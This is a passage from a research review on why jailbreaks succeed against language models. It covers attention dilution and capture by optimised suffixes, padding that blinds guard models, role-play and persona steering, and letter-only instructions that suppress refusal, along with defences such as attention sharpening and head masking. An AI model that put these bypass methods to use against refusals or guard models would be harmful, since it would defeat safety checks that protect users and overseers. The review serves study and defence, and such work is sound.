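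*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers better evidence for a weakness outside safety training. The researchers tested 33 jailbreak techniques on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 313 harmful requests. To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether the models' internal states grouped the same prompts together. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

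Models from one family are likely to share safety training, which could explain this. But Angell and colleagues also trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks then transferred more readily between the imitator and the model it imitated. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, in addition to any gaps in safety training. Such a flaw might also make models distractible, but the experiment doesn't test that, because two models can represent text similarly and both be good at ignoring distractors.

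The 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained and released could be used to test the correlation claim directly, since they have the same size and the same safety training. Researchers would first have to measure how easily the models are distracted, using tasks easy enough for a model with one billion parameters. For a second test, researchers could put each of the 91 wrappings around harmless questions, as Zhu and colleagues did with 28 jailbreaks, and see whether the wrappings that lower accuracy most also get past refusal most often.

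## What attention measurements show

If dilution causes jailbreaks, the request should receive a smaller share of the model's attention when other text surrounds it. Measurements in open-weight models show this drop in several kinds of jailbreak. But in the most closely studied attacks, the attention shifts to a short string that an automated search has fitted to the model, not to large amounts of filler. The clearest evidence of dilution comes from guard models, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, a different task from a chat model's.

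### The arithmetic of dilution

An attention head first computes a score *s* for every token. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

Only the differences between tokens' scores affect their attention weights. A token that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and one that scores 4.6 points higher gets about 100 times as much.

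Suppose a prompt contains a 20-token request and *N* tokens of filler, and each request token scores *d* points more than each filler token. The request's attention share is then

20 × exp(*d*) / (20 × exp(*d*) + *N*).

With no advantage (*d* = 0), the request's share of the attention is 20 / (20 + *N*). The request keeps half of the attention when 20 × exp(*d*) = *N*, or *d* = ln(*N* / 20).

| Filler tokens | Share with equal scores | Advantage needed to keep half | Share with an advantage of 4.6 |
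|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 99% |
| 200 | 9% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 9% |
| 200,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 1% |

With ten times as much filler, a head needs an advantage only 2.3 points larger to keep the same share of its attention on the request. A head that strongly favours the request can therefore keep most of its attention there through a few pages of filler. If its advantage stays fixed, however, enough filler will draw most of its attention away.

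Added text can also take attention from the request by scoring higher. Sixty tokens that each score 3 points more than the request's tokens take as much attention as about 1,200 tokens that score the same as the request's. Unlike dilution, this capture depends on what the added text contains, and a short string can cause it. Both capture and dilution lower the request's attention share, so a lower share alone doesn't show which one happened.

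### The request's share during an attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the request loses as an attack takes shape. They compared the request's attention share inside a jailbreak prompt with its share when it stands alone:

attention rate = share with the wrapping ÷ share without it.

They computed this rate for every head at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. A rate of 1 means the wrapping has not reduced the request's share of attention, and a rate of 0.3 means it has reduced that share by 70 percent.

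The experiments used 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The main attack adds a suffix to the request, a mostly meaningless string that an automated search keeps changing until the model complies. In Gemma 2, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell significantly in the other three models.

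The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so the prompt did not get longer as the rate fell. Dilution can explain at most the initial drop from 1 to 0.8. If attention were spread evenly, adding 60 tokens to a 20-token request with 10 tokens of formatting would cause a larger drop, to about 0.33. The later fall to 0.3 came from changing the suffix's content, so it is an example of capture.

Hu and colleagues then examined two other kinds of attack, one that rewrites the whole prompt by automated search and one that puts invented conversations before the request. It is hard to follow how these prompts develop, so the researchers worked backwards from finished ones, replacing between 12.5 and 100 percent of the wrapping with a placeholder letter. The more wrapping they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

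This shows that the two measures move together, but a row of placeholders is an unusual comparison. Almost any meaningful text might draw more attention than a repeated letter, whether or not it weakens refusal. Harmless prose of the same length would have been a better control. If it lowered the attention rate as much as the jailbreaks did and the model still refused, a lower attention rate could not be enough to cause a jailbreak.

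It is also unclear how a request that has lost most of its attention can still get a competent answer. The loss may matter mainly at the first word of the answer, where Hu and colleagues measured it. That would fit with what Qi and colleagues argue, that refusal depends on the first few words.

### Sharpening attention as a defence

To counter the loss of attention, Hu and colleagues tried a defence that concentrates attention. Before applying the softmax, they divided every score by a number *T* below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. With *T* = 0.4, a token that scored 1 point more than another gets about 12 times its weight instead of 2.7 times. The total attention on the prompt stays the same.

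They tested sharpening on jailbreak prompts that had all worked on the undefended models. It cut the success rate from 100 percent to an average of 51 percent, ranging from 28 percent in Gemma 2 to 75 percent in Mistral. The models' answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse. A judge preferred them to an older model's answers 80.7 percent of the time, down from 83.2 percent.

Part of this improvement probably comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. An attack fitted to one version of a model may stop working after almost any change to it. When Hu and colleagues ran the suffix search again on the sharpened models, the defence made less difference. Average attack success was 42 percent without sharpening, 34 percent with *T* = 0.4 and 23 percent with *T* = 0.2. The *T* = 0.2 setting also reduces answer quality more.

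Even a large drop in attack success would not show that lost attention causes jailbreaks, because sharpening could work in two opposite ways, according to Hu and colleagues. Attention may concentrate on the request, so that the model notices the harm and refuses, or on the wrapping around it, so that the model misses the request and writes nothing harmful about it.

A lower success rate is therefore compatible with both the theory that lost attention causes jailbreaks and its opposite. The second reason even counts somewhat against the theory, because it implies that a request becomes less likely to get a harmful answer as it loses attention. The success rates show only whether an answer was unsafe. Counting refusals separately from off-topic answers would help to tell the two reasons apart, as would measuring whether sharpening raised the request's share of attention.

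### Suffixes that capture attention

A second study of suffix attacks, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), gives better evidence of cause because it changed the attention itself. The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 2B and focused on the marker tokens that software inserts between the user's text and the model's answer. These are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to write.

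Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the suffix from different parts of the text. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the marker tokens, but only occasional attacks failed when they blocked it from other parts, such as the opening of the answer. Blocking attention from the markers usually stopped the attack even when the researchers had written a compliant opening for the model, so the suffix does more than supply a compliant first word.

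They also ran the test in reverse, copying the attention output at the markers from a successful attack prompt into a failed one for the same request. This turned most of the failures into successes, so the crucial step in these attacks happens just before the model starts its answer.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at that point, Ben-Tov and colleagues did not rely on attention weights alone. A token with a large weight may carry little information, and a token with a small weight may carry a lot. They used a dominance score:

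dominance = (**c** · **y**) / (**y** · **y**).

Here **y** is everything the heads in one layer add at the last marker token, and **c** is the portion that comes from one part of the prompt. The scores of all parts add up to 1.

The study compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests. These included optimised suffixes, random characters or words, arbitrary facts, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreak instructions. The optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the attention output, and the request contributed almost nothing.

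This comparison separates distraction by irrelevant text from the effect of optimised suffixes. An arbitrary historical fact added after a request is only a distractor, and it did not dominate as the optimised suffixes did. The hand-written jailbreaks did not either, so this mechanism may not explain why role-play or nesting works.

Optimised suffixes that captured attention more strongly tended to work on more harmful requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the dominance of 350 suffixes and the share of harmful requests that each one unlocked, and found a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was strongest. The relationship persisted when they measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so strong capture is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

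They also tried a defence that, without being given the suffix's location in the prompt, cut the strength of the strongest 1 percent of attention links between the user's text and the markers by 90 percent. Attack success fell from 60 percent to 9 percent in Gemma 2, 16 percent in Qwen2.5 and 24 percent in Llama 3.1. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about 1 point or less.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence is nearly the opposite of sharpening. It weakened the strongest links, whereas Hu and colleagues made strong links stronger, yet both defences reduced attack success. They act on different links, so both could work for the reasons their designers give. But the results also suggest that optimised suffixes depend on a precise pattern of attention that many changes would disrupt. The success of either defence is weaker evidence about the cause than the blocking experiment, which removed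 one specific link.

### An earlier attempt with pruned models

The idea that jailbreaks distract a model's attention from the request predates both of these studies. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) removed some of the least important connections in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models. They then gave the models 225 harmful tasks in ten hand-written wrappings, including four that used role-play.

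Removing 20 percent of the connections raised Llama 2's refusal rate by 8.5 percent on average, but removing 30 percent made it less safe than before. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which initially refused least, hardly changed.

To explain the improvement in Llama 2, Hasan and colleagues measured how much of the attention from the harmful task's tokens went to other tokens in the task rather than to the text wrapped around it. This share also peaked at 20 percent pruning. They concluded that pruned models are less distracted by the text around a harmful task.

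The match is suggestive, but refusals were tested at only four levels of pruning, and two unrelated curves would peak at the same level about a quarter of the time. In a small test with optimised suffixes, resistance peaked at 30 percent pruning instead. Pruning also changes more than attention: the pruned model assigned the jailbreak wording a lower probability than the original model did, which could itself have made it refuse. The attention measure covers links within the task, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later found that the critical links for suffix attacks run to the tokens just before the answer.

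### Guard models and harmful passages in long text

Dilution should be easiest to see when a short harmful passage sits in a large amount of harmless text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested this with guard models in *LongGuard*. They surrounded short texts that existing test sets label safe or unsafe with Wikipedia passages, after removing any passage that a guard model had flagged. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

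The results cover 13 models, two of which were scored with both a strict and a loose threshold, making 15 guards in all. On average, the guards caught 76 percent of the unsafe texts at 256 words and 25 percent at 32,768 words. The table shows six of the 15 guards.

| Guard model | Unsafe caught, 256 words (%) | Unsafe caught, 4,096 words (%) | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words (%) | Safe passed, 256 words (%) | Safe passed, 32,768 words (%) |
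|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |

As the texts got longer, the guards' accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, and several guards passed more of them, so the guards did not simply become erratic. ShieldGemma ended up calling every text safe. At the longest length, however, about 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, so some of WildGuard's decline reflects a general breakdown rather than a failure to notice harm.

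Adding harmless filler to a prompt makes it longer and also reduces the proportion of harmful text. To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues filled other prompts to the same lengths with copies of the harmful text, leaving nothing harmless to dilute it. The guards caught 85 percent of these prompts at 256 words and 68 percent at 32,768. The drop was 18 points, compared with 51 for harmless filler. The researchers conclude that dilution causes most of the decline in detection.

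The remaining 33 points are only a rough estimate of the effect of dilution. Repeating a harmful text hundreds of times gives the guard many chances to detect it, which could offset some of the effect of length. Length may therefore account for more than 18 points of the original drop.

Two other results don't fit dilution by quantity alone. The guards did better when the harmful text came at the very beginning or end than when it came in between, by 31 points for user prompts of 16,384 words. If attention were spread evenly, position wouldn't matter. Their detection rate was also 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a related topic, whereas in the 2023 arithmetic tests, on-topic distractors did more damage than off-topic ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guards sensitive to risk.

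### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined six of the guards internally. They tracked three quantities at the last token before the verdict: the share of attention on the harmful text, the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and the verdict itself.

As the text grew 128 times longer, the harmful text's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. If attention had been spread evenly and the harmful text had been short to begin with, its share would have fallen to around a hundredth. The guards' attention heads were evidently good at finding the harmful text, but they still lost some attention to the filler.

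The score difference shrank too, and in several guards the typical unsafe text got a higher score for "safe". When copies of the harmful text replaced the filler, the attention share rose with length, and in most guards the score difference did not shrink.

Chen and colleagues then calculated partial correlations between the three quantities, controlling for length. They had 48 data points, one for each of six guards at each of eight lengths. The correlations were

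- 0.65 between attention and score
- 0.83 between score and verdict
- 0.56 between attention and verdict.

If attention affected the verdict only through the score, the correlation between attention and the verdict should be about the product of the other two correlations, 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54. The observed value, 0.56, is very close. But the product would be the same if the influence ran in the other direction, or if something else affected the score and the score was related to both attention and the verdict. The link between score and verdict is also almost automatic, because the guard gives whichever verdict scores higher.

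The 48 points aren't independent either, since each guard supplies eight of them. A better-trained guard might both put more attention on harmful text and make better decisions, without the first causing the second. Controlling for length does not remove such differences between guards. Chen and colleagues describe the correlations as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of cause.

An experiment that changed what the guards could attend to came closer to establishing a cause. On texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guards normally caught 47.8 percent of the harmful passages. They caught 70.2 percent when they could see only the harmful text and their own instructions. When an equally short stretch of filler replaced the harmful text, they flagged 24 percent. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only if the harmful text remained. The 24 percent also suggests that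 the guards flagged some of the original 47.8 percent without detecting the harm.

The 5 percent of heads with the most attention on the harmful text accounted for 28 to 52 percent of all the attention it received. To find heads that specifically favour harmful text, Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio of each head's attention per token on the harmful text to its attention per token on the filler. They then chose the 5 percent of heads for which this ratio was most consistently high at all lengths.

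They multiplied the attention from these heads to the harmful text by up to 8 and rescaled the weights so that they added up to one. With a factor of 8, a head that had put 5 percent of its attention on the harmful text would now put 0.40 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 30 percent, there. The share of harmful texts that the guards caught rose by 1.5 percentage points with a factor of 2, 3.8 with a factor of 4 and 6.4 with a factor of 8. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

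Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict, but the largest gain was 6.4 points, compared with 22.4 from hiding the filler entirely. The rest of the loss must involve other heads, information that the filler adds, or changes before the last token.

Chen and colleagues also used these results to build two defences that don't require knowing where the harm is. Sharpening the attention of the selected heads raised the guards' F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, from 40 to as much as 56 on the longest texts. These heads already favour harmful text, so sharpening should direct more attention to it, which avoids some of the ambiguity in the defence by Hu and colleagues. Splitting the text into pieces of 256 words and flagging it if any piece looked unsafe raised the score further, to 78, not far below the guards' 83 on short texts. The long texts contained the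 information needed for the right verdict, but the guards failed to use it when harmless text surrounded it.

### How far guard models resemble chat models

Overlooking harmful text is a failure for a guard model, whose only task is to detect it, but a chat model can't fulfil a harmful request that it overlooks.

The behavioural evidence supports this distinction. Fu and colleagues tested chat models, including GPT-oss-20b, with book text as padding. OpenAI built GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B from GPT-oss-20b, so the two can be roughly compared. The share of harmful text that the guard caught fell by about 15 points at the longest length. Under padding, the chat model's safety fell by 1 point, while its success with harmless requests fell by 20. The guard's loss is therefore much closer to the chat model's loss of ability than to its loss of safety, although the two tests differ in many ways.

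Measurements of attention heads suggest that guard models and chat models have something in common. Developers make guard models by training existing language models further. Chen and colleagues compared the six guards with their starting models on the same texts. Ranking heads by attention to the harmful text gave similar orders for each guard and its starting model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at the longest text length. The guards concentrated more of that attention in their top heads. The very top heads matched less well than the full rankings, and in two guards about a fifth or fewer were the same as in the starting model.

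Guard training therefore seems mostly to strengthen attention heads that could already find a relevant passage in a long text. A chat model probably uses similar heads to find a user's request. If filler dilutes these heads' attention, the model should get worse at both doing the task and detecting harm. That fits what padding does to most recent chat models, but not a jailbreak in which the model still carries out the task.

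Weakened guards can still make jailbreaks easier. Many companies place a guard model in front of a chat model, and a long prompt might get past the guard because of dilution, leaving the chat model to refuse on its own. If it didn't refuse, the guard's failure to ignore irrelevant text would have contributed to the jailbreak, even if the chat model itself was not distracted.

### Attention to distractors in wrong answers

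To connect jailbreaks with ordinary distraction, researchers also need to know where a model's attention goes when a distractor causes a wrong answer. *Lost in the Noise* reports a small test of this on one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant but similar-looking details. For example, one question mentions a cat and a dog, and the distractor gives a probability that the animals have particular weights.

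The model attended strongly to the distractors far more often when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that it made mistakes because it relied on the irrelevant details.

The mistake could also cause some or all of the high attention to the distractor, because the researchers measured attention while the model was generating its answer. Once a reasoning model has started to calculate with the animals' weights, it has to attend to those weights to continue. Measuring attention before the model has written anything about the distractor would help to settle this. The researchers also point out that a model may attend to a distractor to dismiss it.

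Still, in both this result and the results on suffixes, added text draws attention because of what it contains, whether that is plausible-looking numbers or a string fitted to the model. Neither looks like the gradual dilution that Chen and colleagues found in guards. But the resemblance is only in total attention, and many different errors could involve a model attending to the wrong text. Measuring both failures in one model would be more informative, because it could show whether the same heads shift their attention in each.

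### Whether attention weights explain behaviour

Most of these studies assume that a passage that receives more attention has more influence on the answer. Researchers have disputed this since well before the current chat models. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

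They tested this mainly on small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and have a single attention layer. For each word, they measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the word, and how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in it. Attention correlated only weakly with either measure. On movie reviews, the average correlation between attention and sensitivity was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the task was sorting posts into baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1.

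Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the prediction little. They concluded that researchers should not point to the words with the most attention as the reason for a prediction.

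Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the second argument. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

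Researchers first checked whether the tasks needed attention by forcing the network to weight every word equally. Its score on sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights makes little difference on that task. Its score on identifying diabetes from hospital records fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the network's attention weights to a simpler model that considers each word separately. Arbitrary weights should not help this model. The table shows its scores with four sets of weights. The alternative weights come from a second network that they trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

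| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on three of the four tasks and practically tied for best on the fourth. They contain information about which words matter, and on most tasks the alternative weights contain much less.

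These networks are very different from a chat model, which has many layers of attention, so neither result transfers directly. But one of Jain and Wallace's findings suggests a problem that chat models share. Attention agreed much better with word importance in a simple model that processes each word separately than in the recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, the state at each word already contains information about its neighbours, so attention to one word can pass on information from another. The same happens in a chat model after the first layer. A head that attends to a token after the request may still receive information about the request. If it does, a fall in the share of attention on the request itself would overstate how much of that information the model has lost.

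This is a particular problem for Hu and colleagues, who rely on raw weights and treat all heads alike, whether or not a head affects refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues partly avoid it because their dominance score also reflects the information that each token passes on. Like Chen and colleagues, they also changed the attention and recorded the effect on the output, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on whether the weights alone can explain a prediction.

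Even a perfect measure of the request's influence wouldn't explain why some information from the request reaches the answer and some doesn't. In the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, attention must have passed on the task to the start of the answer but lost most of the harmfulness signal, because only attention moves information between tokens. A general fall in the request's attention share would weaken both. For attention to explain the difference, either the heads that pass on the harmfulness signal must stop attending to the request while other heads continue to, which an average over all heads can't show, or the same heads must draw different information from the request, which attention weights can't show.

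## Interventions on heads and activations

Attention weights alone can't show whether a head caused an error or was just active at the same time. Researchers can find out by changing what the head does and running the same prompt again. If the answer changes, the head affects it.

Researchers have three main tools for intervening on heads and activations. Activation patching copies the activations of part of a model from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Head masking stops chosen attention heads from attending to a chosen stretch of text. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, to strengthen or weaken whatever that direction represents.

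Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. An edit that restores refusal can therefore also make a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers have to test for this.

### How a distractor weakens the right answer

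Kukreja and colleagues used these tools to find out why a sentence about computers makes "Berlin" a less likely answer to a question about Germany's capital. They tested five open-weight models, adding either a short irrelevant sentence or an encyclopedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. The models still represented Germany, since the facts they associate with the word were about as easy to detect in their internal states with the added text as without it.

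The damage showed up at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Kukreja and colleagues tried two repairs there on the attention heads in the middle third of the model's layers. In one, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs recorded without the distractor. In the other, they blocked the same heads from attending to the distractor. The table shows how much the distractor lowered the logit of the right answer, and how much of that loss replacing the outputs recovered.

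| Model | Loss, short sentence | Recovered | Loss, long paragraph | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 61% | 1.88 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 57% | 1.57 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.53 | 90% | 1.23 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.38 | 41% | 1.72 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (rose by 0.52) | – | 0.48 | −6% |

In four of the models, replacing the outputs recovered 41 to 90 percent of the loss. Blocking attention to the distractor raised the logit by at most 0.17. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception that Kukreja and colleagues leave out of their summary. The short sentence raised that model's confidence in the right answer, and replacing the outputs did not undo the harm from the long paragraph.

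Pasting in results from a run without the distractor should produce some recovery. The repair also removed 33 to 87 percent of the benefit the models got from a helpful sentence, so it would make a poor defence. The failure of blocking is more informative. Later words take in information from earlier ones, so a middle-layer head that attends only to the question may still pick up the distractor's effects.

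A distractor can therefore worsen a model's answer through heads that hardly attend to it. This makes attention shares limited evidence about jailbreaks, because a harmful request could keep its share of attention and still lose its influence on the answer.

### Ten heads that let distractors in

Direct attention to the distractor matters in some heads. Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by multiplying its attention to the distractor by the drop in its direct support for the right answer, and they call the high scorers intrusion heads. These heads wrote words related to the distractor into the model's prediction, but those words did little to lower the right answer's score. Most of the drop came from the heads drawing less support from the question.

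Masking addresses both problems. Let *P* be what a head takes from the distractor, *U* what it takes from everything else, and *a* the distractor's attention share. Masking changes the head's output from *P* + *U* to

*U* / (1 − *a*).

If the distractor had 25 percent of a head's attention, masking removes its contribution and makes everything else count a third more.

The researchers chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total, and left out heads that also retrieve useful information. On four tests, including GSM-IC, masking the chosen heads recovered an average of 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors. In Mistral-7B, distractors lowered accuracy on GSM-IC from 66 to 38 percent, and masking raised it to 51 percent. The average may be slightly too high, because Kukreja and colleagues report a recovery of 63 percent on the medical test in their main results but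 45 percent over the conditions in which they tried every repair. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 52 percent.

Masking the top 20 heads recovered only 31 percent. Some of those heads retrieve useful information, so a model evidently needs some of the heads that let distractors in.

When the researchers repeated the selection on arithmetic, medical questions and questions about several documents, at least nine of the ten heads matched those they had found with simple facts. Ordinary distraction therefore seems to have a shared mechanism across quite different harmless tasks, so it is reasonable to ask whether refusal depends on the same heads.

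### Whether the same heads affect refusal

Kukreja and colleagues did not test refusal. Their models had no chat training, so they had not learned to refuse, and the researchers say their conclusions do not cover jailbreaks.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on role-play in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They took prompts that contained a fictional scenario and instructions for the answer, then replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with outputs recorded without the scenario, only at the tokens that open the model's answer. The rate of harmful help fell by 56 percentage points on requests not used to choose the heads, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no such effect. Copying the outputs in the other direction, from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it, raised the rate by only 20.5 points, so the scenario must also work through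 other parts of the model.

The instructions worked through different parts of the model. The most influential part was a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately and has no attention to divert. Replacing its output reduced harmful help by 33 points, and replacing three attention heads in a nearby layer reduced it by 29.5 points.

The six heads that mattered for role-play are probably not the ones that let distractors in. All six are in the middle third of the model. Of the top 20 intrusion heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, 17 are in the last third and only two are in the middle, so at most two heads could be in both groups. This comparison is rough because chat training may have changed what some heads do and the two teams selected heads differently.

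To test this directly, researchers could first find a chat model's intrusion heads using only harmless questions and harmless distractors. They would then give the model harmful requests wrapped in padding, nesting or role-play, and mask those heads' attention to the wrapping. As controls, they would mask randomly chosen heads that attend to the wrapping just as strongly, and repeat the experiment with harmless requests.

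If wrapping works by distracting the model, masking the intrusion heads should restore refusal and leave harmless answers intact or improve them. If masking restored refusal under padding but not under role-play, distraction would explain only padding. Conversely, researchers could test whether changing the heads that Chowdhury and colleagues found makes the model better at arithmetic with distractors.

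### Neutral instructions that lower refusal

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to linking the two failures. It reports that models of various types and sizes refused harmful requests less often when the requests included neutral instructions that had no bearing on whether they were harmful.

The researchers then tried to restore refusal in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by steering. A refusal vector derived from prompts without added instructions was not enough, but vectors related to instructions and not to refusal did restore it. The researchers also found evidence that neutral instructions somewhat change the directions along which the model represents refusal.

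Simple dilution doesn't easily explain this result. If the extra text only weakened the refusal signal, adding more of that signal should have made up for the loss. But the result could depend on where and how strongly the researchers steered, and it comes from one small model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes the refusal direction for harmful requests as the same across tasks, and reports that removing it cut refusals of these requests from 68 to 20 percent. The two findings are compatible, because refusal could depend on one direction in every setting and still require something more when a prompt contains other instructions.

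A neutral instruction is irrelevant to the harm, but it also gives the model a task that it would leave undone by refusing. The fall in refusal could therefore come from distraction or from competing objectives. Instruction-related vectors restored refusal, which fits competing objectives somewhat better because it suggests that the way the model represents the instruction matters. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing each instruction with an equally long neutral statement that contains no request.

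### An instruction to answer with one letter

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, made a similar comparison using multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of these questions most of the time when it had to answer in its own words, but almost never refused them in multiple-choice form. In that form, it was about as accurate on the questions it would otherwise refuse as on the rest, so the format did not noticeably reduce its ability.

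The researchers then took 154 questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form and varied the text around the answer options. They measured the probability that the answer would start with "I", the word that opens nearly all of this model's refusals.

| Text added to the question and options | Probability of opening with "I" |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| A sentence saying that the question is multiple-choice | 0.34 to 0.52 |
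| That sentence and an instruction to give only a letter | About 0.05 |

Adding a sentence that only described the question had little effect on refusal, while adding an instruction about the answer almost eliminated it. The result was similar for three wordings, and it made no difference whether the text was in the system prompt or the user's message. This favours competing objectives over distraction as the explanation.

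The measure exaggerates the effect, however, because a model that follows an instruction to write only A, B, C or D can't start with "I", whatever it would otherwise have done. The model's internal states give some independent evidence of the effect. Along the refusal direction, the questions scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones.

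Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05, while the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Switching off random heads had no such effect. The letter heads compete with refusal, but switching them off mostly raised the probability of other words. It did not restore refusal in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

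Making a model more obedient in general can also weaken its refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to follow instructions better made it easier to jailbreak, even though the steering had no harmful purpose.

### Steering a persona without adding text

Steering can also change a model's persona without adding words to the prompt, so dilution can't explain the change. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tried several ways to restore refusal on 313 harmful requests. The table gives the results as percentages.

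| Edit | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Add persona at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Add persona, remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Add persona, add refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 |

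Zhong and Li emphasise that removing the persona at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8 percent, but they had added it at that same layer, so the removal merely cancelled the addition. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. The later the persona was removed, the less refusal recovered, presumably because more layers had already acted on it.

A change of persona can therefore suppress refusal when nothing in the prompt distracts the model. But Zhong and Li derived their direction by telling the model to be compliant, which is close to telling it not to refuse, and this weakens the case. The direction is not simply the reverse of the refusal direction, since the two have a cosine similarity of −0.18, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The steering also damaged the model's answers. More than half were incoherent or only partly harmful, whereas a successful jailbreak needs a competent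 answer.

### Whether the harm signal survives a jailbreak

If wrapping made a model overlook the harm in a request, the model's internal signal of harm should disappear. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested this by comparing the model's activations on requests it handled wrongly with those on requests it handled correctly. At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The model can therefore represent harm correctly and still wrongly accept or refuse a request.

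The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, which removed refusal without any distractor. One would therefore expect the signal to survive whenever something interferes with the decision to refuse.

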